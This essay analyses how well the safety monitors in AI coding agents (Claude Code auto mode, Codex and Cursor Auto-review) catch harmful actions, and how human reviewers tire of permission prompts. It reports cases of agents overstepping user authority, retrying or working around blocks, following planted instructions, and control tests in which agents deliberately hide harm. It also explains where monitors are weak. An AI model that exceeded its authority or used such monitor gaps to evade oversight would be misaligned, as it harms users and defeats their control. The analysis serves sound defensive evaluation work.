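The first sample is easy to get. Nearly all ordinary actions are harmless, so the operator can replay 10,000 logged actions through the monitor and have someone check only those it stopped. If 40 of the stopped actions were harmless, the false-block rate is 0.4%, with a 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

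Harmful actions are much rarer than harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, someone would have to label about 50,000 to find 50 harmful ones. Finding the harmful actions a monitor missed takes even longer. A monitor that misses 17% of harmful actions makes about one miss for every 5,900 actions it allows, so finding ten misses would take almost 1,000 hours at a minute per action.

To test a monitor, developers collect harmful actions from past incidents or write artificial ones. Both methods can give misleading error rates, because incident records include only the mistakes someone noticed, and artificial cases may be much easier or harder to spot than real ones.

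### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) introduced in March 2026, replaces most requests for a user's approval with a monitor. Not every action reaches that monitor:

- Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because users can check and reverse them through version control.
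- Everything else goes to the monitor, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

In the classes used earlier, the first group is mostly R0 and the second is mostly R1, provided the project keeps a version history.

The monitor works in two stages, both of which originally used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter finds nothing suspicious, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model reads the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

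Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic included those, the monitor got worse at recognizing actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Giving it only the actions produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Unlike the best second-tier tests in newborn screening, which measure something new, auto mode's second stage thinks harder about the same evidence.

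### What its error rates mean

Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but exceeded its authority. Each had been refused by an employee or flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | False blocks, ordinary traffic | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
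|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can release them but can't catch anything the filter missed. It removes about 95% of the false blocks and more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

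A rate of 17% means that the monitor missed nine of the 52 overeager actions. For a sample this small, the Wilson formula gives a reasonable 95% interval. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Putting in 9/52 for p and 52 for n gives an interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate on actions like these. The 1,000 artificial leaks give a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%. Neither interval accounts for how the cases were chosen. If people overlook the same harmful actions as the monitor does, those actions will be missing from the 52, and the real miss rate will be higher.

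The formulas for discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) show what the second stage changes:

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1.51 | −1.37 | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | −2.65 | 3.6 | +0.85 |

The monitor gets better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but it also becomes more lenient. Under the same model, if Anthropic had only loosened the filter until it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the filter would have missed about 41% of harmful ones. The second stage blocks the same share of harmless actions but misses 17% of harmful ones, so the extra reasoning is worth having.

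These d′ values assume normal curves of equal width, and they depend on the mix of harmless actions in the test. Most ordinary traffic is easy to recognize as harmless, so a test that used only harmless actions that look alarming, such as deletions the user had requested, would give a lower d′ for the same monitor.

### When the filter alone is better

Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful. For every harmful action that the second stage wrongly releases, it correctly releases about 780 harmless ones. The filter alone is therefore better if a miss costs more than about 780 false blocks. With b for the base rate, and with 1 for the filter and 2 for both stages, the condition is:

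A / B > (1 − b)(F₁ − F₂) / (b(H₁ − H₂)) = (999 × 0.081) / 0.104 ≈ 780

The next table applies this to the earlier action classes and shows the expected cost of errors per 1,000 actions, assuming a false block costs $5.

| Action class | No monitor | Both stages | Filter alone | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version-controlled edit | **$15** | $23 | $426 | $4,995 |
| Shared configuration | $2,180 | **$391** | $568 | $4,995 |
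| Confidential data sent outside | $50,000 | $8,520 | **$3,725** | $4,995 |
| Production data deleted | $500,000 | $85,020 | $33,425 | **$4,995** |

Each class has a different best policy. The result for edits supports Anthropic's decision to let them run unreviewed. For the other classes, an operator with a two-stage monitor could use the filter's output alone for some actions and wait for the second stage on others, without building anything new.

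The table uses the same error rates for every class. Anthropic did not break them down by class, and the lower miss rates for data leaks suggest they vary. The base rate is also a guess. If only 1 in 10,000 actions were harmful, the break-even point would rise from 780 false blocks to about 7,800.

The sample of 52 is also small, so the gap between 6.6% and 17% comes from only five or six actions. Since 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, that figure may be an average over repeated runs. A 95% interval for the gap puts the break-even point between about 370 and 1,700 false blocks. The filter's miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 17%, and if it is above about 9%, blocking every transfer of confidential data would be better than using the filter.

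### The same monitor on harder tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were clear in purpose but often vague about the target, such as a request to cancel "my stale job" when other people had jobs with similar names. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorized. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

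| | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Only actions the monitor reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All actions, low-risk setting | 88.1% | 9.2% |
| All actions, high-risk setting | 74.7% | 34.8% |

The first row measures how well the whole system protects the user, while the second is a better test of the monitor itself. Auto mode allowed all 93 file edits inside the project without review. Ji and colleagues counted the 51 harmful ones as misses in the first row, which is the right choice for measuring the whole system. In the second row, the monitor stopped 27 of the 91 harmful actions it reviewed (about 30%) and 22 of the 69 harmless ones (about 32%), so it had essentially no ability to tell the two apart on these tasks.

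The high-risk setting made the monitor stricter without making it more accurate. In that setting, the monitor stopped more of the harmful actions, but it also stopped nearly four times the share of harmless ones. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because the monitor needs information about who owns a job to recognize that it belongs to someone else, and that information is usually in the tool results that auto mode withholds.

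The test was designed to be difficult, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. When the monitor blocked a command covering several targets, the agent sometimes retried them one at a time, and each further block added to the false-block count. A language model labeled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Ji and colleagues rightly caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%.

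Another way to measure false blocks is to pair each harmful case with a harmless one that looks the same. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 such pairs. The user's request and the agent's command are identical within each pair, but the program the command runs is destructive in one version and harmless in the other. A monitor that judges only the wording of the request and command cannot tell the two versions apart.

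Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the monitor what changed. If the monitor blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in monitor with Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The share of harmless twins blocked at least once fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but that is only a drop from four cases to two.

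A separate comparison, run outside Claude Code, isolated the effect of the evidence. Caper's monitor blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it saw the full conversation but no report of the command's effects. With the report, it blocked 1.0%, and harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The report reduced both errors, which moving a threshold can't do.

Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this benchmark. They also ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as its monitor instead of Anthropic's model, so they did not test the product as sold. Caper can't take back an email or a payment and has to cut off the network during the trial run, so it is most useful for actions whose effects stay on one machine.

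### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands freely. A separate reviewer, Auto-review, approves or denies its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use within OpenAI with 10,000 actions. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

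In a sample of real traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. On artificial cases, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in what the agent had read, but only 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the labels were too strict, and the 90.2% understates how well the monitor did.

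Cursor's monitor, Auto-review, blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption, according to Gomes and McPeak. Its developers started with about 12 hours of employees' sessions and removed duplicates of common actions, which left 6,122 labeled examples. They then added artificial cases of rare dangers, such as reading secrets or changing production data.

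| Monitor | Result on ordinary actions | Result on harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 employee actions | Caught 83% of 52 real overeager actions |
| Codex Auto-review | Denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved | Caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions |
| Cursor Auto-review | Blocked about 4% of reviewed actions | No published catch rate |

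The figures in this table can't be used to rank the three monitors. Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-block rate. OpenAI's 0.9% is a percentage of requests to leave the sandbox, and the seven denials in its example are only 0.07% of all actions. A product can also lower the share of harmless requests it denies by sending more routine requests to the reviewer, without reducing the number of times users are interrupted.

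The catch rates are also hard to compare, because OpenAI used artificial overeager actions and did not publish how many, while Anthropic used real ones. The choice of test actions can greatly affect the result. Auto mode missed 5.7% of artificial data leaks, 17% of real overeager actions and 70% of the actions it reviewed in Ji and colleagues' test. These miss rates vary far more than the two companies' catch rates, which were 83% and 90.3%.

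To compare monitors fairly, an operator would have to run all of them on the same actions, with the same information and labels. Removing duplicate actions, as Cursor's developers did, helps find unusual mistakes but distorts the false-block rate. If the aim is to predict how often a monitor will interrupt users, a harmless command that runs 1,000 times a day should count 1,000 times.

### Why returning a denial to the agent helps

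At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, and assuming errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. If every false block ended the session, long tasks would be impractical.

All three products instead return the reason for the denial to the agent, which can try a safer route. Anthropic says a false block then usually requires only a single retry. In OpenAI's example, the agent continued without help after four of seven denials. If each recovery costs 50 cents and each of the other three denials costs $10, the earlier figure for a false block that interrupts a person, the average cost is about $4.60 per denial. Some of those seven denials were presumably correct, so the recovery rate for false blocks alone could differ.

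A lower cost per false block justifies a stricter threshold. If a false allow costs $2,180, reducing the cost of a false block from $10 to $4.60 lowers the block threshold from about 0.46% to 0.21%.

An agent that is denied an action may look for another way to do the same harm. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex feature, describes an instruction to the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must choose a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in one turn. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry again. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials so that the agent doesn't treat a slow review as evidence that the action is dangerous.

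Auto mode originally stopped the agent and asked a person after three consecutive denials or 20 in a session. This limit would be a problem for an operator who used only the strict filter. The filter wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so an agent would reach 20 denials after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 when both stages are used.

However, good feedback doesn't guarantee a safe result. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a guard that allowed an agent up to two revised attempts after each block. The agent operated a desktop computer and had 45 tasks that were harmless in themselves but involved hazards, such as unrelated files it might overwrite. Without the guard, it finished 17 tasks (37.8%) unsafely. With the guard, it still finished 15 (33.3%) unsafely, and the number of safe successes stayed the same.

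The guard had done much better on single actions, judging 79.9% of 324 human-labeled examples correctly. But about 82% of those examples came from artificial steps or routine work, and the guard judged only half of the 58 actions from hazardous tasks correctly. None of the four guards tested judged more than 57% of these hazardous-task actions correctly, give or take 13 percentage points. These are older models, but operators of newer ones should also check whether a good score on single actions leads to fewer accidents.

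### Later tests of auto mode

By August 2026, Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default for several subscription plans, and its *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several further tests, including a comparison with 1,053 human testers.

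In one of these tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others secret. Anthropic then improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Across both sets, the share of attacks the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the secret set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

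The secret set is the more convincing evidence, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the monitor to fit it. But Anthropic did not publish the false-block rate before and after the change, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from better discrimination, a stricter criterion or both. Since the monitor received new information, better discrimination probably explains at least part of it. Anthropic also warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic, where agents rarely behave so maliciously.

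A second study used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session on a scale from 0 to 10 that accounted for reversibility. A reversible change to a local scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

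Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%, and it was also lower at every other severity level tested. Measuring harm by severity is more useful than counting unauthorized actions, because losing a database is worse than losing a scratch file.

The comparison is seriously limited because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the shares of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

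In a third test, the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the agents were already resisting almost all the attacks and the test shows little about the monitor. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which is better evidence that a monitor helped.

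Ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios. If none of 720 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If those attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and the repeats added no information, the limit would be about 4%.

### Tests with deliberately harmful agents

Most of the tests above concern agents that make mistakes or follow instructions planted by an outsider. In a control evaluation, an agent deliberately tries to cause harm while appearing to do ordinary work, and evaluators measure how often the monitor catches it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes using this kind of test alongside a fixed benchmark and the attacks inserted into real sessions.

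An average catch rate can be misleading when the agent can choose what to attempt. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of nine kinds of harmful action and 50% of a tenth. Its average across the ten kinds is about 94%, but an agent that discovers the weakness faces only a 50% chance of being caught. An operator worried about deliberate harm should look at the lowest catch rate as well as the average.

A monitor's measured catch rate also depends on whether the test counts actions or whole runs. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 96.1% of runs in the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark of harmful agent runs. A run counted as caught if the monitor would have rejected any of its actions. A monitor that caught only 48% of individual harmful actions would still catch about 96% of runs that contained five, if its errors were independent. Such a monitor may be good enough if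 the harm builds up gradually, but not if the first action deletes the database.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to stop an agent that strategically hides its intentions, partly because it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. Control evaluation results should also stay out of the formula for everyday costs, because they measure how a monitor performs against a determined opponent rather than on the ordinary mistakes that the base rate of 1 in 1,000 describes.

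### A test plan for each action class

**Set the target first.** The operator should decide what the test has to show before running it. If the monitor misses none of n independent harmful cases, the operator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below m when:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is below 10%, an operator needs 29 cases with no misses. The number rises to 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If the monitor misses one case, the required totals are 46, 93, 473 and 4,742. An operator who plans for 59 cases, gets one miss and then adds cases until the result looks acceptable no longer has 95% confidence, so the operator should set the number of cases in advance.

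The next table uses the earlier costs and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The last two rows also assume that the monitor blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, as auto mode's filter does.

| Action class | What the test should show | Cases needed if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Version-controlled edit | False-block rate below 0.3% | About 1,000 harmless edits |
| Shared configuration | Miss rate below 10% | 29 harmful changes |
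| Confidential data sent outside | Miss rate below about 9% | 32 harmful transfers |
| Production data deleted | Miss rate below about 0.9% | About 330 harmful deletions |

For edits, a monitor with a false-block rate above 0.3% would cause more loss than it prevented, even if it caught every mistake. The 10% figure for configuration changes is a choice, because a much worse monitor would still be better than none. For the last two classes, the target is the miss rate above which blocking everything would lead to smaller losses. An operator that can't assemble 330 realistic harmful deletions should keep the fixed rule.

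The operator should measure false blocks on a sample of ordinary traffic that covers several weeks, keeps its duplicates and includes enough actions from each class. Someone should check every block, including any caused by a crash or an unreadable reply. If the agent retries one blocked action five times, the operator should record both the five blocks and the single interrupted task.

The set of harmful cases should come from several sources, starting with real incidents and near misses. The operator can then insert harmful actions into copies of real sessions, and run them only in an isolated system. The operator should pair each inserted action with a harmless version, such as a deletion without the user's permission and the same deletion with it. Real, artificial and deliberately hostile cases should have separate error rates, because a combined rate would depend on how many of each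 the set contains.

**Reviewers should look first where misses are most likely.** In a two-stage monitor, that is among the actions that the filter flagged and the second stage released. At auto mode's rates, if 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, about one in 780 of these released actions is harmful, compared with one in 5,900 of all allowed actions. They account for about 61% of the misses. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of the unflagged actions, because the other 39% of misses are among them.

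Confidence intervals for a monitor's error rates should come from independent cases. Actions in one task tend to be similar, so Ji and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole requests, with all their actions, and measured how much the error rates varied. An operator can resample whole sessions or customers in the same way.

The people who adjust the monitor shouldn't see the final test set. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when a new version of a monitor appears or when agents become more dangerous. An operator should also retest after changing the agent, its tools or the information the monitor receives. Each test should measure the rates of both misses and false blocks, because a fall in misses is hard to interpret without knowing how false blocks changed.

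## How human reviewers respond to frequent prompts

When a monitor refers actions to a human reviewer, the system's strictness also depends on how often the reviewer refuses. Suppose the monitor requests approval for every shared-configuration change with at least a 0.23% probability of harm. By the earlier estimate, it flags about 91% of harmful changes. If the reviewer refuses only 13.6% of those harmful changes, the system stops about 12% of all harmful changes. The same monitor working alone would stop so few only if it blocked nothing below an 86% probability of harm, so the company gets the protection of a very loose threshold despite all the interruptions of a strict one.

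The figure of 13.6% comes from the comparison with human testers that Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

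| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If auto mode had asked the testers about the commands it flagged instead of blocking them, the testers would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 commands in the full set. But they would have seen far fewer prompts and might have read them more carefully.

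Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

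Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

The test conditions could have biased the result either way. People tend to take more care when they know they are being watched, but these testers had none of their own work to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably do better, though the study didn't measure by how much. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product, on commands that were clearly dangerous. Auto mode did much worse in Ji and colleagues' test, where it often couldn't determine who owned a job or file. Users often know this, but nobody has compared them with auto mode on such cases.

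The results also leave out how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored the same. Without the refusal rate for harmless prompts, readers can't calculate d′ or tell whether the drop to 5% came from testers paying less attention or becoming more willing to say yes.

Even with these doubts, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss. It also matters for the earlier rule on when to ask a reviewer, which required the reviewer to catch at least 20% of harmful configuration changes if each question costs $1.

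### What a high approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, a figure Anthropic had put at 93% in March, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. A reviewer who refused only those 10 would approve 99.9% of prompts, which is more than these users approve. A reviewer who caught only one of the 10 and refused nothing else would approve 99.99%. That difference is too small to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. At that base rate, most of the 3% of prompts that users refuse must be harmless. Users may have refused them because they changed their minds about what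 they wanted.

The comparison with plans is more informative but still inconclusive. A plan can be wrong in many ways that have nothing to do with danger, so even attentive users would reject more plans than commands. The comparison does show that users are willing to stop the agent when asked about something they understand and care about.

Hospitals have had the same problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction, the ordering software shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*,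 put the average at 79.8%.

Many of those overrides were good decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden interaction alerts in primary care and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, even though they came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors at one hospital had to phone a pharmacist for a password before they could override an alert. They still overrode 65% of alerts, but carelessness is an unlikely explanation because they had discussed the risk with the pharmacist first.

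Drug-allergy alerts give more cause for concern. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 of them in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that similarly high override rates for every type of alert would suggest fatigue, because people who weighed each alert should override the serious ones less often. This test is reasonable, but allergy records contain many errors, and the alerts about severe reactions may have been wrong as often as the others.

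Ray and colleagues also found that fatigue is rarely measured directly. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one defined it in measurable terms, and that one used the number of alerts. Only three covered whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. To do this, an operator would need to know the right answer to a sample of prompts and check whether reviewers give it less often as the weeks pass.

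### Habituation and discounting

Reviewers may approve harmful actions because repetition has dulled their response to prompts, because they have learned that prompts are rarely worth reading, or because they check the prompts but miss harmful actions because these are rare. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

Habituation means responding less to something as it keeps recurring, whether or not it matters. If habituation were the main cause of alert fatigue, a new alert should work best in its first months. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for that pattern in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They tracked responses to six newly introduced reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and found no decline over time. In an earlier study they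 cite, responses to a reminder about recruiting patients for a trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate among clinicians. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 25% of reminders would accept about 18% with one more per visit and 12% with two more. Acceptance was also lower when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient, but it did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw. The study compared different clinicians, so the extra reminders may not have caused all of the difference.

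Users are sensible to discount unreliable warnings. Suppose reading each prompt takes a minute of a user's time, worth $1, and 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful. Reading a prompt about a version-controlled edit saves at most 1.5 cents on average, because a bad edit costs only $15, so it makes sense to approve these edits unread. Reading a prompt about deleting production data saves up to $500 on average. But if both requests appear in the same box with the same button, a user who has learned to approve edits unread may approve the deletion unread too.

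If discounting is the cause, changing how the prompts look won't help for long. The prompts have to be right more often, or users need to be able to tell quickly which ones matter.

### Missing what is rare

Even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Later experiments have found the effect in radiologists and airport baggage screeners as well as students.

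Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one. This shift in criterion was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because the biggest effects came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

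The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Approving prompts may give users similar feedback, since they click "approve", the task continues, and nothing bad seems to happen. Without feedback, the shift was smaller, and in some tasks where people sorted items one at a time, it reversed and they began to count more borderline items as targets. Judging a single command is arguably closer to those tasks than to searching a crowded image, so the laboratory figures for missed targets shouldn't be applied directly to permission prompts.

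Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the missed targets to drifting attention. If they are right, a reviewer may miss a harmful command without judging it at all.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at and splitting the display in two. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate the effect either, so an "approve" button that stays grey for three seconds may achieve little.

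Becker and colleagues had more success with probes, which are extra trials that contain a known target and are followed by feedback on whether the person found it. In one experiment, students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 images. Adding 50 probes at random points helped them find more of the real targets, without a noticeable increase in false alarms. But the benefit depended on how closely the probes resembled the real targets. Practice on fake database deletions might therefore do little to help a reviewer spot a leaked file.

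A monitor can also raise the share of harmful actions among the prompts a reviewer sees. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful and the monitor has auto mode's error rates, about one in six of the actions it flags is harmful. At the shared configuration threshold above, about one in 36 is, or 2.8%. Most experiments in the meta-analysis used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, so a reviewer who sees only flagged changes would still work in conditions where people miss many targets.

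### Bedside alarms

Hospital bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. According to *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, earlier studies found that 72% to 99% of these alarms needed no action.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward needed action. The researchers then timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, and compared this with how many alarms from the same patient had needed no action in the previous two hours.

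| Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, estimated response | Ward, estimated response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The ward's raw response times are more revealing than these estimates, which come from a statistical model. The median response was no slower after 80 or more useless alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes), but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 57.6 minutes instead of 17.8. An operator who tracked only the median time to answer a prompt could miss a similar slowdown.

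The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses or how sick the patients were, so useless alarms may not be the whole explanation. The nurses also had little information when they were away from the bedside, because their phones showed a room number and the word "monitor", with nothing about the patient or the type of alarm.

A larger study by the same group suggests that many false alarms can do little harm if people can tell which ones matter. HealthDay reports that only about half of 1% of more than 11,000 alarms from 100 patients required action, and that slow responses didn't endanger any of the patients. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a potentially lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to the rest. Their responses slowed by 15% with each hour of a shift, so reviewers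 may also catch less later in the day.

Low alert fatigue can be a bad sign. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because they were so ineffective that doctors didn't rely on them.

### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

If too many alerts were the only problem, removing the least useful ones should make doctors pay more attention to the rest. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a Baltimore hospital that stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity in 2014 but kept the severe ones. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

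The next table covers orders with a single alert in the five months before and after the change. Accepting an alert meant cancelling the order.

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate order | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

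The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled after the change, but that doesn't show doctors were reading them more carefully. The earlier rate includes intermediate alerts, which the later one doesn't, and doctors may always have accepted more of the severe ones. They also paid no more attention to the other types of alert. The number of interaction alerts they accepted fell from 398 to 175, and some of the alerts they no longer saw may have been useful. One order in six still set off an alert, so the cut may have been too small to stop doctors from habitually dismissing them.

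A randomized trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units had a better result. When the software warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients, doctors gave 12% fewer of those combinations. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before. The trial introduced alerts in the other four, so the improvement can't all be due to having fewer alerts.

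Cutting prompts therefore seems worthwhile mainly because it saves people's time. An operator should check whether reviewers become careful with the remaining prompts rather than assume they will.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

The monitor should prompt the user only when a wrong action would be harmful and the user likely has relevant information that the monitor lacks. Edits under version control can run without a prompt, and so can cases where the agent can safely finish the task another way after a block. The remaining cases are mostly questions about what the user wants, such as whether "clean up the old copies" was meant to include this database. Most of auto mode's misses depended on questions like this.

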